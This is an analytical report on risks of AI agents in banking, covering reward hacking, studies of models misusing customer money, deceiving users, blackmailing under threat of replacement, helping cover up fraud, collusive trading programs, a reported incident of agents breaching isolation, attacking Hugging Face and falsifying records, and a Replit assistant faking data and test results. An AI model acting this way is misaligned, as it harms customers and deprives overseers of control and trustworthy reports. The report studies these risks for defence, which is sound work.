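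Models differ in whether they follow the firm or the user when their instructions conflict. Menon and colleagues gave agents instructions from the firm to maximise profit, then a user message telling them to minimise emissions. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini followed the firm in every run, while the Gemini 2.5 Flash models and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 rarely did. A bank wouldn't want either behaviour in every case, because an agent that always follows the user would grant any refund a customer asks for, and one that always follows the firm could put an internal deadline ahead of the customer's legal rights.

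The law has to come first, since the bank has no authority to instruct its agent to break it. The bank's specific duties to the customer come next, such as telling her the true price of a loan. Outside those duties, the bank can put its own interests first and need not tell her that a competitor charges less. An instruction to "act in the customer's interest while protecting the bank" leaves the agent to work out these limits for itself, and Danielsson and Uthemann expect conflicting objectives to cause trouble in such cases.

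Even an agent that knows the rules can break them. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) tested 12 models under pressure to meet performance targets, and they broke ethical, legal or safety constraints at rates from 0.0% to 62.8%. When models reviewed their own conduct afterwards, they often judged it unethical. This suggests that they put the target ahead of the rules more than that they didn't know the rules. However, being asked whether conduct was ethical is a strong hint that it might not have been, and the models didn't have that hint while pursuing the target. A separate check that asks the question before each important action might therefore prevent some violations.

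### The comparison with employees

Economists have studied similar divergences among people for decades. In the principal-agent problem, a principal (such as an employer) relies on an agent (such as an employee) who has different aims and whose work the principal can't fully observe. In 1991, Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom extended this to jobs with several tasks and showed that rewarding easily measured tasks draws effort away from the others. For example, a clerk who gets a bonus for each closed dispute will spend less time investigating.

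This happens when the tasks compete for the agent's time. *Power and Limitations of Aggregation in Compound AI Systems* (2026) notes that tasks in these models can also be complements, meaning that work on one makes another easier. If looking up the shop's refunds also helped the agent write its letter faster, scoring the agent on closed cases would discourage the lookup less.

Wang and Huang apply Holmström and Milgrom's result to AI. In their model, the agent divides limited effort between aspects of quality according to the weight it gives each. If the firm values an aspect at *w* and the score rewards it at *r*, the agent gives it a weight of λ*r* + (1 − λ)*w*, where λ, between 0 and 1, is how far the score drives the agent's behaviour rather than the firm's real aims. If the score leaves the aspect out, the weight is only (1 − λ)*w*.

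Suppose the bank cares equally about closing cases and deciding them correctly, but its score rewards only closing them, with *r* equal to *w*. If quality in each rises with the square root of effort, the agent should spend 20 of its 40 steps on deciding correctly. It spends 8 when λ is 0.5 and 18 when λ is 0.1.

Wang and Huang conclude that reward hacking is structural, not a bug that engineers can fix. They prove that some distortion remains whenever the score leaves out something the firm values, but not that the distortion is large. The difference between 8 steps and 18 matters a great deal to a bank. They suggest estimating λ by comparing how an agent behaves with and without evaluation. They also suggest calculating the distortion in advance from the reward model, the software that scores answers during training. A bank that rents a foundation model can make this calculation for its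 own score but usually has no access to the supplier's reward model.

Agents, like employees, shift their effort towards whatever their score measures, but most of the ways employers limit this in employees do not carry over to agents. An employer can weaken a harmful incentive by replacing an employee's bonus with a flat salary. An agent has no salary, and removing its score does not remove habits it has already learned in training. An employee who might fake records also risks dismissal, prosecution and the loss of a career. A bank can write "you will be shut down for breaking the rules" in an agent's instructions, but this can affect the model only as text it processes, and the bank would have to test whether it works. Retraining or replacing the agent changes later behaviour even if the threat did not deter it earlier.

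Employees also have motives that nobody measures, such as professional pride or embarrassment at cheating a customer. Most clerks told to maximise closed cases would understand that they shouldn't refund everyone, and a colleague might correct those who didn't.

In some respects an agent is easier to manage than a clerk. It doesn't get tired or resent being watched. The bank can also run the same dispute a thousand times with small changes to find out what affects the decision, which no employer could do with a person.

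### An agent that meets a bad sales target

Suppose a bank tells an agent to sell as many units as possible of an investment that locks up customers' money for five years. The agent offers it to 1,000 customers a day, states the terms accurately, and persuades one in four to buy. The investment suits only 200 of the 1,000, so offering it only to them would produce 50 sales. By offering it to everyone, the agent makes 250 sales and meets its target, but 200 of those sales are to customers the investment doesn't suit.

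Whether the agent is misaligned depends on what the bank intends. Suppose the agent can sell to 250 customers a day, but the product suits only 50 of them. Each sale earns the bank £500, and each unsuitable sale later costs it £2,000 in compensation. Selling to everyone brings in £125,000 a day but later costs £400,000, while selling only to suitable customers earns £25,000. Even a bank that cared only about profit would prefer fewer sales, so the sales target is a bad proxy for what the bank wants, and an agent pursuing it has diverged from the bank's goal. The bank may not find out for years, because complaints arrive long after the fees.

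But if the managers expect few complaints, know that most of the sales are unsuitable, and want them anyway, the agent is doing what the bank intends. The bank's goals conflict with its customers' interests and with any law that requires suitable sales, and a better-aligned agent would only serve the bank's intentions more effectively. What managers do when they learn of the sales is better evidence of those intentions than written policies against mis-selling, which don't settle the question if the bank keeps the target after seeing the results.

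In a 2024 press release, the FSB instead describes misaligned AI systems as ones "not calibrated to operate within legal, regulatory, and ethical boundaries". By that standard, the agent is misaligned in both versions of the case if its sales are unlawful. This suits a supervisor, who has to stop the sales whatever the managers intended. Measuring alignment against the firm's intentions is more useful for deciding what to fix, because a new score would help only in the first version.

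The Financial Stability Board's draft links unsuitable recommendations to incomplete, outdated or badly calibrated data. If the agent sold the product to a customer because her file wrongly showed she wouldn't need the money for ten years, the failure was operational rather than the result of a misaligned goal.

The bank could block unsuitable sales with software that compares each order with the customer's profile. But if an AI agent with a sales target also fills in the profile, it has an incentive to ask leading questions until the sale appears suitable. Someone with no sales target should record the profile, or at least confirm it with the customer.

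An agent could also refuse to make the unsuitable sales. It would then be misaligned with a bank that wanted them, though customers would be better off. Some models might well refuse, given that at least one in the benchmark of performance targets broke no constraints. But instructions can strongly encourage the opposite. BusinessDay reports that testers told Claude Opus 4.6 to do whatever it took to maximise its bank balance in a simulated vending business, and that it made $8,017, more than either of the rivals named, using methods that troubled the researchers. A bank that gives its sales agent a similar instruction can't reasonably blame the model for following it.

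## Experiments on agents that break rules in financial settings

Researchers test how often an agent will break a rule to reach its goal by building simulated firms in which obeying the rule means missing the goal. In many of these experiments, a language model plays a trader, a chief executive or an office assistant. Like the refund agent, it reads about a situation and decides what to do, although it may make only one decision. Other experiments use Q-learning, a much simpler method in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn rewards. A Q-learning program reads no instructions, so it can't disobey any, but it can learn behaviour that would be illegal if human traders agreed on it.

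### Insider tips and customers' money

In 2023, Jérémy Scheurer and colleagues at Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, had models play a stock trader who receives inside information. Most of the models were versions of GPT-4. *Chat Bankman-Fried* (Biancotti, Camassa and colleagues, 2024) reports that the model traded on the information if it had the right incentives, although Scheurer's team had told it to avoid doing so. The study's other main finding is its title, *Large language models can strategically deceive their users when put under pressure*. GPT-4 is now several generations old, so the study matters mainly because later tests followed its design.

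Biancotti and colleagues, who work at the Bank of Italy but wrote in a personal capacity, based their test on the 2022 collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, later received a 25-year prison sentence for fraud.

In the test, each model plays Naga, the chief executive of a firm that trades seashells for its customers. The researchers tell Naga that the $300,000 in the firm's bank account all belongs to customers and that he may use it only to fill their orders. They also tell him to maximise revenue over the life of the firm. Then Ursus, who runs the firm's own trading division, emails that he can't repay a loan due the next day, so the firm will have to close. He asks to borrow customers' money for a few more trades and expects to return it by the end of the day. Naga can refuse, send half or send everything, and the researchers count either payment as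 misuse.

Twelve models each went through this version 500 times. OpenAI's o1-preview misused the money in 10% of runs, GPT-4 Turbo in 41% and GPT-4o mini in 47%. The other nine models did so in 75% to 100% of runs, with GPT-4o the highest.

Two of the three options count as misuse, so a model that chose at random would score 67%. A score of 75% is therefore weak evidence that a model leans towards misuse, but chance can't explain GPT-4o's 100%. The models' written answers suggest that many did not recognise the payment as illegal. They often treated customers' trust as one more risk to weigh against the possible profit, and only o1-preview correctly applied fiduciary duty, the legal duty to put a client's interests first. Some of the misuse may therefore reflect poor legal knowledge. However, the researchers had given the models the rule in plain words, so they didn't need legal knowledge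 to identify the payment as wrong.

As controls, the researchers varied seven features of the story, such as Naga's appetite for risk and whether the industry is regulated. Each feature had a neutral version, one meant to encourage misuse and one meant to discourage it. The researchers ran each of the 3⁷ = 2,187 combinations 25 times, for a total of 54,675 runs per model. Models misused the money less often when Naga disliked risk, expected little profit from the trades or did not fully trust Ursus's abilities. Regulation also reduced misuse, especially for o1-preview. Llama 3.1 8B's misuse rate never fell below 60%, even with the strongest discouragement, and o1-preview's never rose above 70%, even with the strongest encouragement.

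The possibility of internal audits reduced misconduct only in o1-preview, and o3-mini misused the money more often when the firm had strong governance. Biancotti and colleagues suggest that most models treated audits as a check on whether they had lost money rather than whether they had taken it. A bank should therefore not assume that mentioning audits in an agent's instructions will make the agent more careful.

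The researchers also found no significant relationship between a model's misuse rate and its score on MMLU, a common test of knowledge and problem-solving. However, higher-scoring models responded more strongly to changes in the story, so the wording of a bank's instructions may matter more as models improve.

The test is narrow. Naga can't ask a lawyer or negotiate with the lender, and according to a post introducing *Chat Bankman-Fried*, the research had not yet tackled deception.

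### Blackmail and cover-ups in simulated companies

In 2025, Anthropic published *Agentic Misalignment*, a study of whether models would act against the company they worked for. The simulated companies were not financial firms, but a bank's agent could have similar access to email and internal files. Willison's blog post about the study, also titled *Agentic Misalignment*, describes the earlier test that inspired it. Anthropic gave its Claude Opus 4 model emails implying that the company would soon replace it and that the engineer in charge of the replacement was having an affair. The model often threatened to reveal the affair.

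The new study covered 16 models. According to VentureBeat, leading models resorted to blackmail in 65% to 96% of runs when they faced both a threat of shutdown and a conflict between their goal and the company's. Fortune (2025) reports that under the same two pressures, most models took actions that led to an executive's death in a constructed scenario. These rates come from an extreme combination of circumstances and are not estimates of the chance that an office agent will blackmail someone.

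*Agentic Misalignment* tests whether an agent will harm its own company. A bank may be more likely to face an agent that breaks the law on the bank's behalf, since the bank gives it business targets. *I must delete the evidence* (2026) adapts Anthropic's scenario to test this. The researchers instructed 16 models to protect a company's profitability, then gave them a scenario in which this meant helping to cover up fraud and violence. Twelve models went along with the cover-up in at least half of the runs, and seven of those did so systematically. Claude Sonnet 3.5, Claude Sonnet 4, o3 and GPT-5.2 resisted.

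The researchers developed the scenario on Gemini 2.5 Flash. They describe their "a-ha" moment as the first time the model explicitly stated that it was covering up fraud and violence for profit. A scenario chosen this way can show that the behaviour is possible, but it reveals little about how common it is.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet misused customers' money in 76% of runs in the seashell test, but in another study it resisted helping to hide fraud and violence. The two studies may have used different versions of the model. Another possible explanation is that violence makes the wrongdoing obvious, while a one-day loan between two parts of a firm looks like ordinary business. If so, a bank should worry less about openly criminal requests to an agent than about transactions that look routine but take some legal knowledge to recognize as illegal.

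*FinSafetyBench* (2026), a bilingual set of financial test cases, includes openly criminal instructions. A model that refuses all of them could still fail the seashell test, because nobody in that test explicitly asks Naga for help with a crime.

### Trading programs that learn to hold back

Companies can also harm a market by jointly restraining competition and sharing monopoly profits. In financial markets, this can mean trading less on valuable information. Suppose two traders know what an asset is really worth. If both buy heavily, they push up the price and reduce each other's profit. Each would earn more if both held back, but each is tempted to buy more while the other holds back.

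The size of this temptation follows from a standard market model that *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (Tran and Yu, 2026) uses for its experiments. In the table below, each trader's competitive profit is set at £100 per period, and each unit ordered moves the price by a fixed amount.

| Behaviour | Trader A's profit | Trader B's profit |
|---|---|---|
| Both compete | £100.00 | £100.00 |
| Both hold back | £112.50 | £112.50 |
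| A cheats while B holds back | £126.56 | £84.38 |

A gains £14.06 by cheating for one period. But if B responds by competing for the next two periods, A loses £12.50 in each and ends up worse off. The threat of this punishment normally holds a cartel together.

*AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025) tests whether Q-learning programs learn to trade less aggressively without communicating. Two programs trade a series of short-lived assets. Other participants trade at random, which partly hides the programs' orders, and a market maker sets the price after seeing the total of all orders.

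Each program is essentially a large table. For every combination of the last price, the last asset's value and the current asset's value, the table holds an estimate of how much each of 15 possible orders will earn, now and later. With 31 price levels and 10 asset values, that comes to 31 × 10 × 10 × 15 = 46,500 numbers. After each trade, the program updates one of them:

new estimate = 0.99 × old estimate + 0.01 × (profit just earned + 0.95 × best estimate for the next situation)

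The programs mostly choose orders at random at first, then increasingly choose the order with the highest estimate. Dou and colleagues ran 1,000 sessions of each experiment and ended a session only when neither program's strategy had changed for a million periods.

The programs learned to hold back and earned more than the competitive profit in a wide range of markets. How they did this depended on how much random trading there was. With little random trading, and many investors who respond to prices but not to news, the last price was a good sign of whether both programs had held back. If it had moved sharply, both programs traded aggressively for a while as punishment and then held back again, although no one had programmed them to punish.

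When there was a lot of random trading, both programs traded too cautiously because of a flaw in how they learned. A large order sometimes coincides with random trades in the same direction and loses a great deal of money. The program then lowers its estimate of the profit from large orders and stops placing them, so it never gets the results that would correct the estimate. If a large order is lucky instead, the program keeps placing similar ones until the estimate comes back down.

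Whichever way the programs learned to hold back, prices reflected the assets' true value less accurately, and other investors found it harder to trade without moving the price. Increasing the number of informed traders weakened the effect.

Brown (2025), in *Wharton’s Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects to the word "collusion", which he takes to mean a secret agreement. Dou and colleagues state from the outset that there was no agreement, communication or intent. They also accept that the flaw in learning may not count as collusion under a stricter definition. The word matters a great deal in law, because competition authorities usually look for communication or shared intent, but it matters less to a pension fund, which gets a worse price whatever the behaviour is called.

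Real firms' programs may also never learn this. The sessions took between 20 million and 50 billion periods, and at one trade a second, even 20 million would take about 230 days of nonstop trading. Dou and colleagues reply that firms often train such programs in simulated markets first. But rival firms would not normally train their programs against each other, so the programs would be less likely to learn to punish each other. The flaw in learning could be a more realistic concern, because each program could develop it separately, from random losses alone.

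### Testing whether collusion is enforced

A cartel and a group of badly trained programs can both earn high profits, but they need different remedies. To tell them apart, Tran and Yu test how a program would respond to cheating. They copy a running market, including all its future random events, and force one firm in the copy to cheat by cutting its price for one period. For example, if both firms were charging 1.81, the cheater might charge 1.63. If its rival then charges 1.63 in the copy but 1.81 in the original, the rival has matched the cut in full. Even without a cartel, a firm that cares only about its current profit would match roughly 30% to 45% of the cut.

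Tran and Yu tested Q-learning programs, small language models that they trained by trial and error, and 13 language models that they prompted without further training. These agents either traded an asset or set prices for a product. In the table below, 0 is a fully competitive outcome and 1 is the outcome a cartel would choose.

| System | Language model? | Task | Outcome | Rival's response to cheating | Did cheating pay? |
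|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | No | Pricing | 0.73 | 1.3 times the cut | No |
| Q-learning | No | Trading | 0.86 | None | Yes |
| Qwen3-0.6B, trained against copies of itself | Yes | Pricing | 0.06 | None | No clear effect |
| Qwen3-0.6B, trained against a rival that copied its last price | Yes | Pricing | 1.17 | None | Yes |
| Qwen3-0.6B, trained against a rival that cheated | Yes | Pricing | 1.16 | Equal to the cut | No |
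| GPT-5.2, instructions only | Yes | Pricing | 1.23 | Equal to the cut | No clear effect |
| GPT-5.5, instructions only | Yes | Trading | 0.01 to 0.04 | None | No clear effect |

The Q-learning traders held back their trading almost as much as a cartel would, but did not punish cheating. Tran and Yu attribute this to the learning flaw that Dou and colleagues describe. As a check, they tested a program that considered only its current profit, so the threat of punishment could not have deterred it. That program held back even more. In a market with less random trading, the rival did respond to cheating, but too weakly to make cheating unprofitable.

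The two versions of Qwen3-0.6B with high prices each charge about the cartel price and earn the same profit when facing a copy of themselves. However, the version trained against a copying rival does not punish cheating, while the one trained against a cheating rival matches price cuts. This punishment is fragile, because it appeared in only four of nine training runs and deterred only large cuts. The model is also very small by current standards.

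Only GPT-5.2, of the nine language models that set prices from instructions alone, punished cheating, and just two of its eight sessions resembled a cartel. Other models reached high prices by following fixed rules that ignored the market. For example, some of these models gave different results when Tran and Yu multiplied every price by ten, which makes no economic difference. Most of the agents that wrote about starting a price war never started one, so a supervisor who relied on an agent's written plans could wrongly accuse it of running a cartel.

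According to *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026), Agrawal and colleagues (2025) found that language-model sellers in simulated auctions colluded more when they could communicate directly. Instructions about oversight or urgency also changed their behaviour. Overall, the evidence that language-model agents form real cartels on their own is weak. It is stronger for Q-learning programs, but mainly in pricing rather than trading.

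### Agents outside their authorised scope in 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI ran a cybersecurity evaluation in which agents had to exploit weaknesses in software. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another found a way to communicate and exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, an outside company that hosts AI models and data, mainly to learn how the evaluation's scoring worked. Their written reasoning indicated that they recognised the attack as out of scope, but they joined it anyway.

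These agents engaged in reward hacking as a large group, although nobody had written a fictional scenario to tempt them into misconduct. Many of those that looked for ways to cheat needed a passing score on tasks that a mistake in the evaluation had made impossible. The agents also researched ways to alter the records of their own actions, and METR found small-scale falsification in about 7% of the records it evaluated.

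METR's findings have several limits. Its three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on AI agents, which they call "often-unreliable", to analyse the records. OpenAI could redact non-public information, although METR states that the report notes any redaction important to its conclusions. Redwood Research (2026) estimates that GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for only about 5% of the activity. The agents also ran on an internal OpenAI model, known for its persistence, that banks could not have paid to use.

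METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases so far in which agents took steps clearly against their users' intentions. In 25 of them, the agents both exceeded their scope and engaged in some form of deception. METR began the list for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot study of agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The list doesn't include the number of tasks that agents completed without incident, so readers can't calculate a failure rate from it.

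In September 2026, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. OpenAI found the problem before customers could use the model, but the result means that the problem has persisted in some of the newest models.

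### From the laboratory to the bank

The case that these results should worry banks depends on three premises:

- Language models sometimes break rules when they are under pressure to reach a goal.
- The agents that banks deploy meet similar pressure.
- A bank's ordinary controls may not catch the violation in time.

Models that break rules in these experiments may only be playing a part. Naga trades seashells and gets a desperate email from a colleague, and a model might continue the story the way such stories usually go. The fictional details could therefore affect how often models misbehave. They are a weaker reason to doubt that the behaviour occurs, because a bank's instructions also give its agent a part to play, and any payment the agent then makes is real.

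The prompts are also leading. Biancotti and colleagues tell Naga to maximise revenue, warn him that the firm is about to close, and offer him two ways to misuse the money but only one way to refuse. Some models would surely misuse it less often if the choices were fairer. However, the researchers also tried wording that discouraged misuse. The strongest version could make GPT-4o refuse, but Llama 3.1 8B still misused the money in most runs.

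Newer models have done better in some tests, but progress has been uneven. GPT-5.2 refused to help cover up crimes, and in the simulated portfolio tests, newer models mostly kept to their assigned goals where older ones had drifted. In the seashell test, however, o3-mini, the newest of the twelve models, misused the money in 85% of runs, while o1-preview, four months older, did so in 10%. OpenAI's decision on GPT-6.1 Astra is more recent evidence that the problem remains. The premise requires only that some current models sometimes break rules, and there is good evidence that they do.

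Kurshan, Balch and Byrd (2025) argue in *The Agentic Regulator* that banks' usual checks on models, such as testing a model once before use and periodically reviewing it by hand, are inadequate for agents. The refund agent closes about 125,000 cases between quarterly reviews, so a repeated violation could do a lot of damage before anyone checked.

Banks also have faster controls. A real version of Naga would probably need a second person's approval to move customers' money, and the payment system could block the transfer automatically. These controls work well against visibly forbidden actions, such as a payment over the limit. They work less well against a refund that the customer isn't owed but that is within the limit and goes to the right account. Harmful behaviour that emerges between several firms' systems is even harder to catch, and Danielsson and Uthemann expect AI to evade oversight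 of it easily. Their argument is theoretical, but no single bank can see how its competitors' programs would respond to cheating. The premise therefore holds for only some violations, and a bank can reduce the problem by adding checks.

The weakest premise is that deployed agents face pressure similar to that in the experiments. These combine circumstances that rarely occur together, such as imminent bankruptcy, a colleague who asks for customers' money and an agent that can send it on its own. In one of Anthropic's scenarios, the agent learns that an executive who plans to replace it is having an affair, a situation that a refund agent will probably never encounter. Fortune reported in 2025 that the models of the time were not in a position to act out Anthropic's scenarios.

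Ordinary working conditions can also put pressure on an agent to break rules. A score that rewards closed cases creates that pressure in every case, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face were trying to pass impossible tasks. A bank could easily create an impossible task by accident, for example by requiring its agent to settle every dispute within a day when some shops take three days to answer. The agent might then falsely record that a shop had confirmed something. However, the Hugging Face agents had tools for breaking into software and had been assigned to use them, so their behaviour is weak evidence of what a refund agent would do with a payment tool and a letter template.

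Mild pressure is therefore common in banks, but the high violation rates in the experiments mostly come from severe pressure, which is rare. The size of the risk depends heavily on how often a bank's agents face a real conflict between a target and a rule, and nobody has published a count. Suppose the refund agent breaks the rule in 10% of such conflicts, the rate for the best model in the seashell test, and the bank's controls catch half of the violations. Five violations a day then go unnoticed if one case in 20 contains a conflict, compared with about one every 200 working days if one case in 20,000 does.

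A bank can narrow this range more easily than an outside researcher. It could search its past disputes for those where the quickest way to close the case would have broken a rule, then run its own agent on them with its real instructions and score. The agent might still behave differently if it detected the test, but the bank would learn how often these conflicts arise and what its agent does in them, without inventing a crisis.

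## Escalation inside a firm: how one error spreads through connected systems

A wrong refund can do harm beyond its own case, as when the fraud system blocked payments to the furniture shop. In *Are we sleepwalking into an agentic AI crisis?*, an opinion piece for the American Bankers Association's journal, Damle (2025) warns that an error in classifying one transaction can spread through linked systems and other agents until the firm breaks a rule or misstates its accounts. He gives no example from a bank, but the refund agent shows how it might happen.

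### A misread fee code

Suppose a card company charges shops a small fee for each refund and marks the refund with a fee code. When the company introduces a new code, the refund agent interprets it as a failed refund and pays the customer again.

The misreading affects 15% of the agent's 200 cases an hour, so the agent makes 30 wrong refunds an hour, costing the bank £9,000. The payment tool allows each refund because it is under the £5,000 limit and goes to the right customer's account. After ten hours the bank has lost £90,000 and holds 300 wrong dispute records.

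Three other systems read each of these records. The fraud system counts complaints against the shop, a recovery system claims the £300 back from the shop, and the customer's file records how often she disputes payments. The bank therefore has 900 more suspect entries. Many of them will be correct, since the customer did dispute a payment whether or not the bank should have paid her. But staff have to check every entry to find the wrong ones, which takes 30 hours at two minutes each.

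### Wrong records and unchecked messages

The recovery system is an ordinary program that accepts any record in the right format. It takes £300 from the furniture shop, which has now paid for the same table twice. The shop objects. If the bank sends the objection to the refund agent, the agent reads the same fee code, again concludes that the shop's refund failed, and rejects the objection. The bank's records then contain two decisions that seem to confirm each other, both based on the same misreading.

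Agents can also pass errors to each other in messages. Suppose the refund agent writes that the fee code "suggests the shop's refund may have failed". A second agent, which summarises problems with shops, shortens this to "refund failed". A third agent, which reviews the shops' own loans from the bank, writes that the shop doesn't honour refunds. The doubt has disappeared, although nobody has looked at the payment again. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, point out that agents that work together have to compress what they know into messages, which loses information. The bank could reduce the problem by giving each message a field that shows whether anyone has confirmed the claim, and a link to the payment records behind it.

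### Shared memory

Without memory, the agent would interpret the new code separately each time and might get it wrong only occasionally. If there were 30 such cases an hour and it misread the code in one of every 50, it would make a wrong refund about every 100 minutes. But suppose that after the first wrong refund it stores a note that the code means "refund failed, pay the customer". All twenty or so copies of the agent can retrieve the note, and the bank is soon making 30 wrong refunds an hour. Switching to a better model may not help, because the new model will read the same note.

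EFR warns that agents may treat their own past decisions as authoritative. Its examples are a credit agent that compares new applicants with those it has already rejected, and an underwriting agent that reuses the reasons for old settlements and becomes less sensitive to new evidence. Such a loop can continue even if employees formally oversee the agent, probably because a reviewer who compares a new decision with earlier ones will find that they match.

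A note about what a code means therefore needs more checking than a note about one customer's case. The bank could let the agent propose notes about codes but require an employee to approve each one before other copies of the agent can read it.

### Retries and repairs

Software often retries failed requests automatically, and the retries multiply when several layers of software do this. If the software around the agent, the payment tool and the connection to the card network each try every request they receive three times, one payment request can become 27. This adds traffic when the payment system is already having trouble, so it can also delay payments unrelated to refunds. Damle describes a related problem in which an agent gets stuck in a loop and runs up a six-figure computing bill. EFR recommends circuit breakers, which stop calls to a tool that keeps failing.

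A script retries by repeating the same request, but an agent may change it. If the payment system rejects a refund as a duplicate, the agent might open a new case and pay from there. To prevent this, the unique reference needs to be tied to the disputed card payment rather than to each case, so that a second refund of the same payment fails whichever case it comes from.

EFR also suggests a two-phase commit for actions that a firm can't reverse. Each system confirms that it is ready to make its part of the change, and the change goes ahead only once all have confirmed. This prevents half-finished changes, such as a payment with no matching record. It wouldn't prevent the fee code error, because all the systems would record the same wrong refund.

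Repairs can create new errors. The bank has 300 wrong records to correct and 900 suspect entries to check. If 5% of these 1,200 tasks go wrong, the repair creates 60 new errors. A quick repair could do more harm, because the bank might take back every refund in a case that contained the new code, including some that it owed for other reasons. Customers would also see unexplained £300 withdrawals on their statements and dispute them, which would send new cases to the refund agent.

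The bank should first stop the agent from misreading the code, then correct the dispute records, and then correct the systems that read them. If the fraud system rebuilds its complaint counts from the dispute records every night, any counts corrected before the records will be wrong again after the next rebuild. Repairs take longer if copies of the same data are scattered across the firm. Research reported by PYMNTS found that 30% of surveyed financial firms considered data quality and fragmentation their largest obstacle to further use of AI.

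Damle cites a case outside finance in which an AI coding assistant made by Replit reportedly wiped a live database at SaaStr, a start-up, then generated fake data that included 4,000 non-existent users. It also fabricated reports and falsified test results. The fake data would have made the database harder to restore, because anyone repairing it would have had to deal with false records as well as missing ones.

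### Why end-of-day checks find the fault late

Reconciliation means comparing two sets of records of the same transactions to find differences. Many firms do it at the end of the day, which made more sense when people did the work. A clerk who handled 40 disputes a day and misread the code in 15% of them would have made six wrong refunds by the evening, costing £1,800, whereas the agent makes 300 wrong refunds in the same time.

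| When the bank stops the error | Wrong refunds | Money lost | Further entries to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| After one hour | 30 | £9,000 | 90 |
| After four hours | 120 | £36,000 | 360 |
| End of the first day | 300 | £90,000 | 900 |
| End of the second day | 600 | £180,000 | 1,800 |

The other systems also act before the evening, so the fraud system may already have blocked several shops by then. EFR says more generally that agents' failures may spread faster than traditional controls can detect or limit them.

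Reconciliation might also miss the fault. The payment system shows a £300 refund, the accounts show £300 going out, and the dispute record shows an approved claim for £300. These records agree because they all come from the same wrong decision. The bank would find a difference only if it compared its refunds with the shops' refund records, which the agent misread. Customers who receive too much money are also less likely to complain than those who receive too little.

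An automatic check on the agent's decisions could work much faster. Suppose 80% of claims are normally valid, so the agent pays about 160 of the 200 customers it handles in an hour. If the misread code makes it pay another 30 it would otherwise have refused, it pays 190. An alarm set at 180 would almost certainly go off within the first hour, while chance alone would trigger it in fewer than one hour in a thousand. The alarm would not identify the cause, though, and a large shop going bankrupt could also set it off. It would also miss an error that caused as many wrong refusals as wrong payments.

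### How far an error spreads

Suppose each wrong record causes *R* other wrong records on average. Then *N* initial errors cause *NR* more, which cause *NR*² more, and so on. If *R* is below 1, each round is smaller than the one before it, and the total is

*N* + *NR* + *NR*² + … = *N*/(1 − *R*).

With *R* at 0.5, the 300 wrong refund records become 600 errors in total. In the first round, 150 of the 900 suspect entries are wrong, and another 150 errors follow in later rounds. With *R* at 0.9, the total is 3,000. If *R* is exactly 1, every round adds another 300 errors until someone stops the process. Above 1, each round adds more errors than the last. At 1.2, the total reaches about 9,600 after ten rounds and keeps growing without limit.

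*R* depends on how many systems read each record and how often a reading produces a new error. Three systems that each go wrong 30% of the time give an *R* of 0.9. Connecting a fourth system with the same error rate raises *R* to 1.2, and errors then grow without limit. Disconnecting one of the original three lowers it to 0.6, which cuts the total from 3,000 to 750. A bank that adds an agent should therefore ask what will read the agent's output, as well as how accurate the agent is. The bank can also lower *R* with checks. A check that catches half of all new wrong records before anything reads them reduces an *R* of 1.2 to 0.6.

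The speed of the spread also matters. With *R* at 0.9, the 300 errors grow to about 1,400 after five rounds. If the bank's systems exchange records once a night, that takes five days, and an employee may well notice the errors before then. If agents pass records on every ten minutes, the same growth takes 50 minutes.

The formula is only a rough guide, because *R* changes as errors spread. It falls when errors reach records that are already wrong, and it jumps if an error gets into shared memory. The formula also counts errors, not money, so 3,000 errors could be mostly harmless or could all be wrong payments. A bank can estimate *R* by putting wrong records into a test copy of its connected systems and counting how many other records go wrong.

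### Knight Capital

The US broker Knight Capital lost over $460 million in 2012 because of an error that grew in this way without any AI. The *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013) from Knight's regulator, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), describes what happened. Knight agreed to the order without admitting or denying its findings.

Knight used an automatic router to split customers' orders into smaller ones for the market. The router still contained an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg kept a running count of the shares traded so that it would stop once it had filled the customer's order. In 2005, Knight moved the count to another part of the code and didn't test whether Power Peg still worked. In July 2012, it wrote a new function to replace Power Peg and reused the setting that had once switched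 Power Peg on. A technician then failed to copy the new code to one of the router's eight servers. Knight didn't require a second technician to check the work, and nobody did.

On 1 August, that server received 212 customer orders with the setting switched on. Power Peg started and kept sending orders to the market after it had filled the customers' orders. Another part of Knight's system had recorded that the orders were complete, but it didn't send this information to the router. In 45 minutes, Knight made over 4 million trades in 154 stocks, or about 19,000 trades for each customer order. In effect *R* was 1, because each wrong order was followed by another for as long as the router ran.

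Knight had several chances to find the fault sooner. Starting at about 8:01 that morning, before the market opened at 9:30, its systems sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight hadn't designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. After the opening, senior staff saw a large position building up in an account with a $2 million limit. The limit wasn't connected to the router, so the orders continued. The monitoring screen didn't show the limit, sent no automatic alerts and ran late when trading was heavy. The account also held trades from several sources, so staff couldn't quickly work out which source the position came from.

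The SEC lists several missing controls, including a comparison of the orders leaving the router with those entering it. This simple check would have shown thousands of orders going out for each one coming in. The SEC (2013) announced that Knight would pay $12 million to settle the charges, in the agency's first enforcement action under a rule on brokers' access to markets.

An AI agent would probably do damage more slowly than Knight's router, which made about 1,500 trades a second. The refund agent closes a case every 18 seconds. But the agent's errors would be harder to see, because 300 extra refunds of £300 look much like any other refunds, whereas Knight had billions of dollars in unwanted shares within the hour.

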